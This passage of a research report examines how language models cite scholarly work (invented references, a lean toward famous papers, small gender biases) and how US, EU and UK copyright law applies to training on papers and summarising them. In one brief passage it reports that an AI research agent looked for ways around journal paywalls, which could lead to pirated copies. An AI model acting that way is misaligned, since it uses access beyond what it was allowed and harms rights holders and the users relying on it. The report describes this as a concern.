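| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 743 | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 359 | 78.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 362 | 77.3% |

The two GPT-5 models invented the fewest references and named the most famous papers. They also gave only about half as many references as the other models, so they may be accurate partly because they stick to familiar papers. However, Naser's prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, so naming famous papers was partly a result of following the prompt.

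Naser also found that a title was real 95.6% of the time if at least three models cited it, but only 16.5% of the time if just one did. Keeping only the references that several models cite is therefore a simple way to remove invented ones. It probably removes many obscure real ones too, because models are most likely to cite the same paper when it is famous.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 conference papers on language processing from 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time. Six models were given the sentences on either side, wrote a replacement and chose which works to cite. They were not asked for influential work, but in sentences that supported a claim, the works they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by human authors (3.6 times for GPT-5.1).

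The models also criticised less. About 19% of the human sentences contrasted the cited work with another result or method, compared with 11–17% of the models' sentences. In one case, the human authors cited a paper arguing that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 replaced it with a paper suggesting that this ability had emerged. For someone looking for a hypothesis, missing a dispute like this may be worse than missing an obscure paper, because disputes show what is still worth testing.

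On the other hand, human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7–10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. Algaba and colleagues also found that models produced fewer self-citations. An ornithologist with no connections in her field could gain from this, but only if the model can surface her work.

### Choosing from search results

A search tool can cite papers that the model has never memorised, so it could make obscure work easier to find. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million views and downloads of preprints to study what changed when Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people who arrived from Google, people who arrived from Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, and 26% more books. Authors who started using language models also went on to cite work with about 2% fewer citations.

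This is the opposite of what the audits of memory would suggest. Two likely explanations are that researchers don't simply copy what a model recalls and that search finds papers the model wouldn't have recalled. But someone who uses a model only to polish an abstract would count as a user and may choose references without it. The data also end in June 2024, before research agents became common. The Bing result is better evidence that search helps, though it concerns what people opened rather than what they cited.

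Search tools can also favor open-access papers. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, searches about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open access. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked it ten questions about research metrics. Each search returned 235 to 255 passages from the full texts and no more than 19 abstracts. A paywalled paper therefore had much less chance of appearing, however relevant it was. Many journals charge authors to make a paper free to read, so authors whose funders will pay have an advantage.

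When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated the questions four days later, Asta cited a noticeably different set of papers. The ecologist could run her search twice and might find the robin study the second time.

Search may not restore the missing criticism either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, about 10% of its sentences were contrasting, roughly the same as without search, compared with a third of the human sentences in the same sample. They didn't test whether search led the model to less famous papers. The newest models in any of these audits date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

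### Gender, race and country

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether authors' names affect which papers a model selects. The study took 660 papers from 22 fields and put clearly male or clearly female names on the works those papers cited. Four models then chose the ten most relevant works from lists of 20, 30 or 48. Each work appeared under both kinds of name, so its quality could not explain a difference in how often the models chose it.

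None of the models showed a significant preference when a list had equal numbers of male and female names. In unequal lists, GPT-4o favoured male names even when they were the minority, while Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour the majority gender. The effects were small. Judging by He's overall figures, GPT-4o chose a work roughly 2–9% more often when it carried a male name, depending on the mix, and Claude Sonnet chose one about 4% more often when it carried a name of the majority gender.

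Even small preferences can add up, and a preference for the majority gender works against women in any field where most authors are men. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Hiding authors' names while a model ranks papers would be more reliable, since the model can judge relevance from titles and abstracts alone.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no such bias, but it tested which scholars models recall rather than which they select. Three models were asked to name 50 important scholars in each of four AI fields, and their answers were compared with lists of leading scholars. The mix of gender, race and country did not differ significantly between the models' lists and the reference lists. The models named slightly more people from developing countries, though this could be chance. With only 50 names in each list, the study could easily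 have missed a preference as small as the one in He's study. Matching the field's leaders also means naming mostly men, so a model can pass this test and still repeat an existing imbalance.

Tian and colleagues also seem to disagree with Algaba and colleagues about famous papers, but their result is no reason to doubt the larger audits. Tian and colleagues report a preference for highly cited work in their abstract, but in their own test the papers that the models recommended had fewer citations on average than those on the comparison list. The team had picked the comparison papers partly by citation count, so the models could hardly have recommended more famous ones.

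People are also biased in whom they cite. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that papers in its "WW" category, presumably those with women as first and last authors, received 11.5% fewer citations than expected at conferences and 3.8% fewer in journals. These figures measure something different from He's but are similar in size, so there is little sign that models are much more biased than human authors.

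Names may matter more when a model judges quality. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) cites an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which three models rated papers more highly under the names of top male economists than under those of top female economists or no name. A researcher who asks a model for the best papers on a topic may therefore get a less fair list than one who asks only for relevant papers.

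### Other languages and regional journals

Suppose the robin study was published in Portuguese in a Brazilian journal. Most current models can translate it, but that only helps if they find it. There is little direct evidence on how well they find such papers, and the audits above mostly cover English-language work.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the main bibliographic databases focus on English-language publications and on richer countries, so citation counts are skewed the same way. A tool that sorts papers by citations would therefore rank the robin study low even if its database included it. Naser cites a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which models invented over 80% of their references when the prompt mentioned lower-income countries. Mugaanyi and colleagues checked the references only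 against the CrossRef registry, so real papers in unregistered local journals could have been counted as invented.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search used less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines did. This finding is about news, but the models may well underuse local research journals too.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) lists SciELO, Redalyc and AJOL among the platforms that make research from Latin America and Africa free to read. The models' lean towards open-access papers should in principle help journals on these platforms, but none of these studies tested whether it does. The ecologist could search SciELO herself in Portuguese, using a model to translate the query and the results. This would take a few minutes and would not depend on how many people had cited the robin study.

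### Writing in a second language

The best evidence of who gains comes from Kusumegi and colleagues' data on preprints. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who started using a language model increased their output by 43% in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by 89% in the repositories for biology and social science. The increases for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries ranged from 24% to 46%.

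A name is a crude guide to someone's first language, and the models may not have caused the increases. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models make writing in English easier. In the biology repository, authors with Asian names also gained significantly more if they worked in Asia than if they worked in an English-speaking country. The other two repositories showed no such significant difference.

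Kusumegi and colleagues warn that once polished writing no longer signals careful work, editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That could cancel part of the benefit that a little-known researcher in Hanoi, for example, gets from writing better English.

Researchers who lack collaborators could also gain, but there is much less evidence for this. Kusumegi and colleagues hypothesize that models might replace some of the informal advice that well-connected scientists give one another, such as how to design an experiment. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, also expect AI agents to open research to more people. They cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which generative AI raised productivity most among less skilled workers. However, the experiment tested writing tasks, and a researcher working alone may most need a colleague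 who points out when an idea is wrong.

### Access to the best models

These gains depend on which model a researcher can use. OpenAI's results on 372 mathematics problems came from a model it had not released. Its Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents, probably more than most mathematics departments could afford to run. Researchers at AI companies can therefore work on problems in ways that others can't.

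People who can afford only smaller models can also have more invented references to catch. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-nano invented references at twice the rate of the larger GPT-5-mini. Meta's Llama 4 Scout invented 49.4% of its references, compared with 33.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

But money and permission don't fully determine access. In Naser's audit, the five models that anyone can download invented 41.3% of their references on average, compared with 42.3% for the five closed models. Kusumegi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy that found scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibited it.

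### Junior posts

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so later answers might have been gloomier.

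The survey measures what people expect, not how many posts have been lost. It reached fewer than five people per institution on average, and the most worried people may have been the most likely to reply. Mathematicians may also have more to fear than junior ecologists, because a model can't do fieldwork.

The worry is still reasonable. Professors have long given junior researchers the literature searches, programming and routine calculations that models now do quickly. This work also trains the juniors, and Feng and Liu list devalued expertise and weakened training among the harms of handing it to models. A department that hires fewer juniors because a model can do their tasks saves money now, but in twenty years it may struggle to find anyone who can judge the model's ideas.

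## May scholarly papers be used to train language models without permission?

US courts have not settled this question. In 2025 two California judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the same defence from a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's text. The main case about journal articles, *Elsevier v. Meta*, has not reached trial. The European Union and the United Kingdom have specific exceptions for text and data mining (computer analysis of large bodies of text), which give university researchers firmer rights than they have in the US.

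### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not its facts, methods or ideas, a rule lawyers call the idea–expression distinction. If the ecologist reads about another scientist's way of comparing Sundays with weekdays, she may use it without permission. Using it without credit would be bad scholarship but not copyright infringement.

A project in materials science shows how the distinction applies to training. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026), a white paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how researchers there collected about 12,000 papers that reported how to make metal oxides. People marked the relevant details in some of the papers, and the researchers trained a neural network on those examples to extract the same kinds of details from the rest. They then trained a second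 model on the resulting database to propose recipes for new materials.

Suppose one of these papers reports that chemists mixed two powders, heated them at 700 °C for 12 hours and cooled them slowly. Anyone may put the ingredients, temperature and time in a table, and a model may learn that such oxides tend to form at around 700 °C. A patent, which is a separate right, could restrict use of the process. If the paper also explains over three paragraphs why slow cooling gave better crystals, copyright protects the wording of those paragraphs but not the explanation.

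However, a computer can't extract the temperature without first copying the text. Developers download and save whole articles for training, including the protected wording, which would normally require permission even if the finished model never repeats a sentence. Schneider and colleagues note that in most lawsuits nobody disputes this copying, only whether fair use excuses it. It is less clear whether a model's weights also count as a copy.

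### Four factors, applied to a journal article

US judges weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. There is no formula for combining them, but the first and fourth usually matter most.

The first factor is the purpose of the use, and it favours "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose. A model that proposes oxide recipes serves a quite different purpose from the papers it learned from, whereas a model that writes review articles comes closer to serving the same one. It also helps if the research is non-commercial, though this is not essential. The most useful precedent for universities is *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), in which academic libraries had copied whole books so that people could search them without seeing the text. The court called this "a quintessentially transformative use".

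The second factor is the nature of the work. Factual writing gets weaker protection than creative writing, so copying a paper on metal oxides is easier to justify under this factor than copying a novel. The third factor is how much of the work is copied. Developers copy entire articles. This would normally count against them, but judges have accepted copying whole works when the purpose requires it.

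The fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work, is harder to apply to journals. Copyright is meant to encourage people to write by letting them earn money from it, but most scientists write papers for credit and would continue if sales fell. Publishers, which organise peer review and editing, would lose income, so they can show financial harm more easily than they can show that training would lead to fewer papers.

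### The rulings so far

The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three main rulings on training. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* gives the trial court's results in *Ross*, and Schneider and colleagues describe the reasoning in the other two rulings.

| Factor | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
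|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Copyright owner | Developer | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Copyright owner | Copyright owner |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Copyright owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Ruling on training | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes. The trial judge compared the questions with the headnotes and the original opinions. Where a question closely matched a headnote but not the opinion, the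 judge found that the headnote had clearly been copied, and this was true of 2,243 headnotes.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for "a highly similar purpose" in order to compete directly. This was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

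The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in California, where many of the lawsuits against AI companies are. ROSS's tool also generated no text and only returned passages from court opinions. It did the same job as the product it had learned from, whereas a chemistry model trained on journal articles doesn't obviously compete with a journal.

Even so, Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the decision to help copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger matters for scientific papers because there are few ways to write "heated at 700 °C for 12 hours", and protecting sentences like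 that would come close to protecting the fact itself.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use and "exceedingly" transformative, comparing the model to a reader who learns to write. The authors complained that Claude would help people write competing books, but Alsup thought this was like objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books.

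Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate sites and kept them in a central library. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", as Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) reports. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims, and the court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers books but not journal articles, and it makes an appeals court less likely to review Alsup's ruling on training.

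Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models. He also found the training transformative but was much more worried about its effect on the market. He argued that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a sentence. He called this "market dilution" argument "potentially winning", but the authors had presented no evidence for it. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

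Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) points out that Chhabria's remarks about dilution were not part of his decision, so other judges don't have to follow them. But the remarks show future plaintiffs what evidence to collect.

Alsup and Chhabria agreed that authors can't count lost fees for training licences as market harm. That argument would be circular, because any unpaid use costs the owner the fee that the user might have paid, so copyright owners would always win the fourth factor. The trial judge in *Ross* took the opposite view. He thought it was enough that copying affected "a potential market for AI training data" (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). This disagreement matters especially to journals, because their publishers already sell training licences.

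In June 2026 the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, before the rest of their case was over (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Meta (2026) opposed the request. The authors' claims about how Meta obtained and shared the books are still before the trial court.

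### Elsevier v. Meta

Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on May 5, 2026. Four other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow joined the suit. In their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they allege that Meta took millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites by torrenting, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it to others. They also allege that Meta copied works from scraped web pages, copied them again to train each new Llama model, and removed copyright notices to hide where the text came from. They accuse Zuckerberg of personally authorising the infringement.

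The publishers want to represent a class of copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026) says the proposed class includes owners of journal articles as well as books, if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Scientists who kept their copyright could be members. But most authors in commercial journals sign their copyright over to the publisher, which makes the publisher the class member. Those authors can't opt out or vote on a settlement. One of the publishers' five sample articles, about a rare liver tumour, reports publicly funded research and is free to read online.

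The publishers designed the suit to provide the evidence missing in *Kadrey*, according to Holland & Knight's *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices In Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (2026). The publishers allege that Llama can write full-length scientific papers, replacement textbook chapters, and summaries that people could use instead of the originals.

This argument is stronger for textbooks than for research articles. A student can learn basic chemistry from a chapter written by a model, but model-written text can't replace a paper that reports a new experiment. A summary could replace a research article for some readers, but copyright doesn't protect the findings, so a summary may take only those. The publishers will need evidence that libraries or readers bought less because of Llama, which will probably be easier to get for textbooks.

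The publishers also say that Meta destroyed a market for licences. They allege that Meta approached publishers about paying for their works, then dropped the talks on Zuckerberg's instructions. If true, this undermines any claim that licences were impossible to get, but it doesn't address the objection that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular.

Meta's main defence is likely to be fair use, which succeeded in *Kadrey*. According to Schneider and colleagues, Meta argued to the US Copyright Office that training has a different purpose from the works themselves, that models produce new content that doesn't replace the originals, and that the public benefits of good models outweigh the copyright concerns. These arguments don't directly answer the claims about pirated copies. In *Kadrey*, though, Chhabria thought that using pirated books was only potentially relevant to whether the training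 was fair.

Chhabria will probably hear this case too. A New York judge sent it to California on September 25, 2026, according to *Joint letter* (2026) from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright suits. On October 22 Chhabria ruled that it was related to *Kadrey*, which normally means that the same judge takes both. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to Kadrey* (2026) also reports that he has set the first Meta trial for May 3, 2027. If he hears the publishers' case, they will have a judge who takes market dilution seriously but has already refused to count lost licence fees.

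Google has asked to move a similar suit over its Gemini models from New York to California. The judge heard arguments on October 8 and reserved her decision (PayAuthors, *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit*, 2026). More rulings will follow, since copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November 2026 (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

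### Mining rights in the EU and the UK

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research by universities, other research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums. They may copy any work they can lawfully access, for example through a subscription. Publishers can't opt out, and contract terms that forbid such mining have no effect.

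Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose. But copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For works online, this normally means posting a notice that software can read. A commercial developer may therefore train on a freely available paper unless its publisher has opted out, while a university may mine it for research regardless. Both exceptions require lawful access, so neither covers papers from a pirate site.

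The directive is older than ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about whether "mining" includes training a model that writes text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 implies that mining can include such training, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. However, in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could repeat. The same reasoning could apply to a model that repeats paragraphs from a journal article.

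The UK has had a narrower exception since 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. As in Article 3, a contract can't take this right away. Companies that want to train commercial models in the UK generally need permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for them that copyright holders could opt out of, much like Article 4. Writers and musicians protested, ministers dropped the proposal as their preferred option, and the 2014 exception still applies.

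UK copyright law also does little to restrict training that takes place abroad. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI over an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

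Suppose the ecologist wants to train a small model on 5,000 birdsong papers from journals her university subscribes to. At a German university, she could do so for research even if the publisher's contract forbids it. At a British one she could too, unless the project counted as commercial, which it might if a company hoped to sell the result. At an American university she would have a good fair use argument, but Schneider and colleagues warn that US libraries' contracts for digital journals can effectively remove such rights. She could therefore be in a worse legal position with a subscription than with printed copies of the same papers.

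### What authors receive

Publishers increasingly sell AI companies the right to train on their catalogues. Schneider and colleagues cite deals by several academic publishers and say that little or none of the money reaches authors.

Cambridge University Press is more generous than most publishers. It asks authors whether they want to take part and offers a 20% royalty to those whose contracts pay royalties, mostly book authors. Schneider and colleagues calculate that if a $5 million deal covered all of the roughly 141,000 books the press published from 2014 to 2024, the authors' share would be $1 million, or about $7 a book. Journal authors usually get nothing.

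Other book authors have been paid much more. HarperCollins offered some of its authors a few thousand dollars a book in a deal with Microsoft, and the Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 a book before costs and any split with the publisher. A deal covering the same 141,000 books would have to be worth about $2.1 billion to pay authors $3,000 a book on the Cambridge terms. The payments are small mainly because each deal covers so many works, so even a good royalty rate would bring most scientists very little.

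Authors who never agreed to AI licensing may have some legal protection. In *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that newspapers could not put freelance articles into electronic databases when the writers had licensed them only for print. By analogy, an author who gave a publisher limited rights before language models existed could argue that those rights don't cover training a model. A scientist who signed over the whole copyright would have a much weaker case.

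### What open licences require

An article that is free to read may still need permission for copying. To give everyone that permission, the authors or publisher have to attach an open licence, such as one of the Creative Commons licences. The most common one for journal articles, CC BY, lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the authors. Others forbid commercial use or the sharing of adapted versions.

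A language model seems unlikely to meet the credit requirement. A developer could publish a list of the papers in its training data, but a model can't normally identify which of them shaped a given sentence. Authors Alliance notes that no court has directly decided whether these licences permit training. *Elsevier v. Meta* could lead to a decision, because the proposed class includes only works that Meta used without authorisation, and the court may have to decide whether that includes CC BY articles.

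The terms of an open licence matter only when a developer needs permission. If training is fair use in the US, or falls under a text and data mining exception in Europe, a developer can ignore the licence. A non-commercial licence therefore does not guarantee that a paper won't be used for commercial training. It may not stop the publisher from selling the article either. In a comment on Authors Alliance's article, a reader quotes Elsevier terms that give the company the exclusive right to license commercial reuse of papers under non-commercial licences.

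### Should developers have to pay?

The best argument for licensing is that AI companies make money from work that publishers paid to edit and distribute. Licence fees could support journals and university presses while their income is falling. Some scholars also want a say in how models represent their work. Times Higher Education's *'Open season' on scholars' rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight* reports that legal and publishing experts think academics may end up supporting Elsevier, which many of them have boycotted.

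But a licensing system would do little for the scientists who wrote the papers, as the $7 example shows, and it could hurt them as readers. A large company can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, while a university laboratory usually can't. Publishers could also refuse permission for research that threatens their own products. Elsevier, for example, sells a database used to calculate how often journals are cited. Schneider and colleagues warn that if copyright owners could keep their papers out of the training data for a new measure of scientific impact, they could bias the results and hold back alternatives to existing measures.

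It makes sense to let universities train on papers for research without paying, but to require companies to get a licence for commercial models, at least where publishers want one. EU and UK law already come close to this, and Schneider and colleagues think US courts could also treat academic and commercial training differently. But research models don't always stay in universities. If MIT released its oxide model and a chemical company built a product on it, the company would benefit from 12,000 papers without having copied any.

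## What does copyright allow when a tool retrieves and summarises papers?

Copyright lets anyone report what a paper found. But a tool usually has to copy a paper's text to summarise it, and its operator may need permission for that copying or for a summary too close to the original wording. Courts have only begun to decide such cases. In November 2025 a New York judge let news publishers pursue a claim over AI summaries, and the EU's highest court has not yet ruled in a similar case against Google. For researchers, a library contract or a promise of confidentiality often sets tighter limits than copyright.

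### Why retrieval differs from training

A retrieval tool picks out articles that match the user's question and may repeat much of their text, whereas nobody can normally tell which articles shaped an answer that a model gives from its training. A publisher can therefore prove copying by a retrieval tool more easily, and can argue more convincingly that people read the answer instead of the article. But the tool can link to its sources, and its owner can delete an article if the publisher objects.

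The US Copyright Office analyses retrieval separately from training in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report from May 2025. It thinks that training a general-purpose model on varied text will often be transformative, but that retrieval is less likely to be when a tool summarises or abridges articles instead of linking to them. The Office's example is news, but a summary of a research paper also serves part of the paper's purpose. Judges don't have to follow the report, and it leaves the question of who is liable for infringing answers to a later part.

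A company could therefore win a fair use case over training and lose one over retrieval. The appeals court that ruled against ROSS's legal search tool said it was not deciding a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in such cases soon. A literature tool that competes with a publisher's own search product would resemble ROSS's tool more closely than a chemistry model does.

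### Four places where a tool may copy

Suppose the ecologist asks a literature tool why city blackbirds sing early. The company that runs the tool downloaded and stored the papers months ago. That is the clearest copying in the process, and in the US the company needs permission or a fair use defence for it. The *HathiTrust* ruling supports that defence, but a tool that writes answers from stored papers goes further than the libraries' search in that case. Other tools fetch pages from the web when a user asks a question, and the Copyright Office concludes that both designs make copies.

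The company also converts each passage into a list of numbers for searching, and the resulting index may be a copy too. A JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers, and the Office notes that people need not be able to perceive a copy directly. It was discussing model weights, but the same reasoning could apply to a search index. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues used such lists to recover 92% of passages about two dozen words long, word for word. Even if an index is a copy, one that only helps people find papers has a good fair use defence.

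When the ecologist asks a question, the tool loads the best passages into the model's input. Copies that last only a moment do not count under US law. An appeals court held that a system made no copy when it stored small pieces of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds. Retrieved passages may last much longer, because many chatbots keep a conversation history that can include them.

Finally, the tool shows its answer, which may repeat or closely paraphrase the papers. This is the only one of the four steps the ecologist sees.

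How a tool gets its papers matters too, because US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. Stein (2025), a federal judge in New York, ruled in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that ignoring this file does not count as bypassing such a measure, and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Copying the pages may still infringe copyright.

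A paywall is a more serious barrier. The Copyright Office cites a professor who saw OpenAI's Deep Research look for "alternative ways of getting access to paywalled articles". Such a search could find either a pirated copy or a preprint that the scientists posted legally, and the summary might look the same either way.

### When a summary infringes

A paper might say, "Until the first bus, the ring road belongs to the blackbirds, who start 41 minutes before sunrise on weekdays but lie in until 29 on Sundays." A tool that writes that the blackbirds start 41 minutes before sunrise on weekdays and 29 minutes before on Sundays reports only facts. If it writes that the birds own the ring road until the buses come and lie in on Sundays, it borrows the writer's expression, though one sentence is probably too little to infringe. The risk of infringement grows if the tool follows the whole discussion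 in the same order, with the same examples and similar phrasing. Replacing some words with synonyms doesn't remove the risk, because close paraphrase can infringe too.

An abstract can also infringe copyright. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a US appeals court found that the English abstracts of Japanese news articles sold by one company were "not in the least 'transformative'", because most were direct translations. A literature tool that displays a paper's published abstract likewise copies the whole abstract.

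Summarising fiction carries more copyright risk than summarising science. Judge Stein has let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's plot summaries, according to *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. A novelist invents a plot, so a summary can take protected material without copying a sentence, but anyone may summarise a paper's findings.

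### Advance Local v. Cohere

The most relevant US ruling concerns Cohere, whose Command models answer questions for businesses. News and magazine publishers allege that Command retrieves their articles and gives users exact copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that Command put the facts into new sentences, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused on November 13, 2025.

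According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), McMahon accepted that anyone may use the facts and compared only the original elements of how the publishers presented them. Of the publishers' 75 examples, 50 contained exact copying and 25 mixed exact copying with close paraphrase. She declined to set an amount of copying below which a summary is always safe.

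This ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't decide who wins. The examples contained so much exact copying that McMahon didn't have to decide whether a summary in entirely new words could infringe. She also didn't rule on fair use. Cohere had not challenged the claims about copying for training and live retrieval, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, so those are undecided too. The two sides have since been gathering evidence, and Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that the publishers must hand over their newsroom rules on AI.

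McMahon let the publishers argue that Cohere is liable both for producing the summaries and for contributing to infringement by its users. Under the second argument, users would also be infringers. She thought it could be enough that Cohere had reason to know about their infringement. Other courts required more, and a related case was then before the Supreme Court.

The publishers' own investigators produced the examples. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whether ordinary users get similar answers will probably matter at trial. The ecologist's question about blackbirds is ordinary use, unlike a request for the full text of a paywalled article, which is an attempt to get a copy.

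### Like Company v. Google

In 2023, a Hungarian website run by Like Company reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google's chatbot later summarised the article for a user and described a 25-metre pool that was not in the article, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. The company sued, and a Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in April 2025. The judges heard arguments on March 10, 2026 and are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

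On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, published a non-binding recommendation. He thinks a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's rights in two ways, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). It may get the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports the facts does not infringe in the second way.

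Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles free to read have implicitly agreed to this use. But he finds that the dolphin summary doesn't appear to meet his test. The invented pool makes the summary less like the article, so an error that misleads readers may help Google in court.

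Journal publishers can rely on ordinary copyright, but not on the right that Like Company is claiming. The EU directive that created that right gives it to press publishers and excludes scientific journals. Ordinary copyright could be stricter about short extracts. In *Infopaq* (2009), the same court ruled that 11 words of an article can be protected if they reflect the writer's own creative choices. Szpunar's distinction between facts and expression would still apply.

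The right to refuse may also be of little use in practice. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can really bargain with companies like Google. A small ornithology journal that refused permission might disappear from the tools its readers use.

### What library contracts forbid

If a university library's contract with a publisher bars users from putting articles into AI tools, a researcher who does so may cause a breach even if the copying is fair use. The publisher may then suspend access for the whole university. A ban that broad could also cover translation software and programs that read articles aloud to blind researchers.

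Libraries want contracts that preserve readers' rights under copyright law, which Schneider and colleagues describe as a long-standing aim at MIT. One method is a savings clause, which states that nothing in the contract limits fair use. The clause applies to new tools without renegotiation, although the two sides may still disagree about what counts as fair use. In 2024 the University of California's libraries publicly opposed publishers' attempts to restrict AI uses that fair use would permit.

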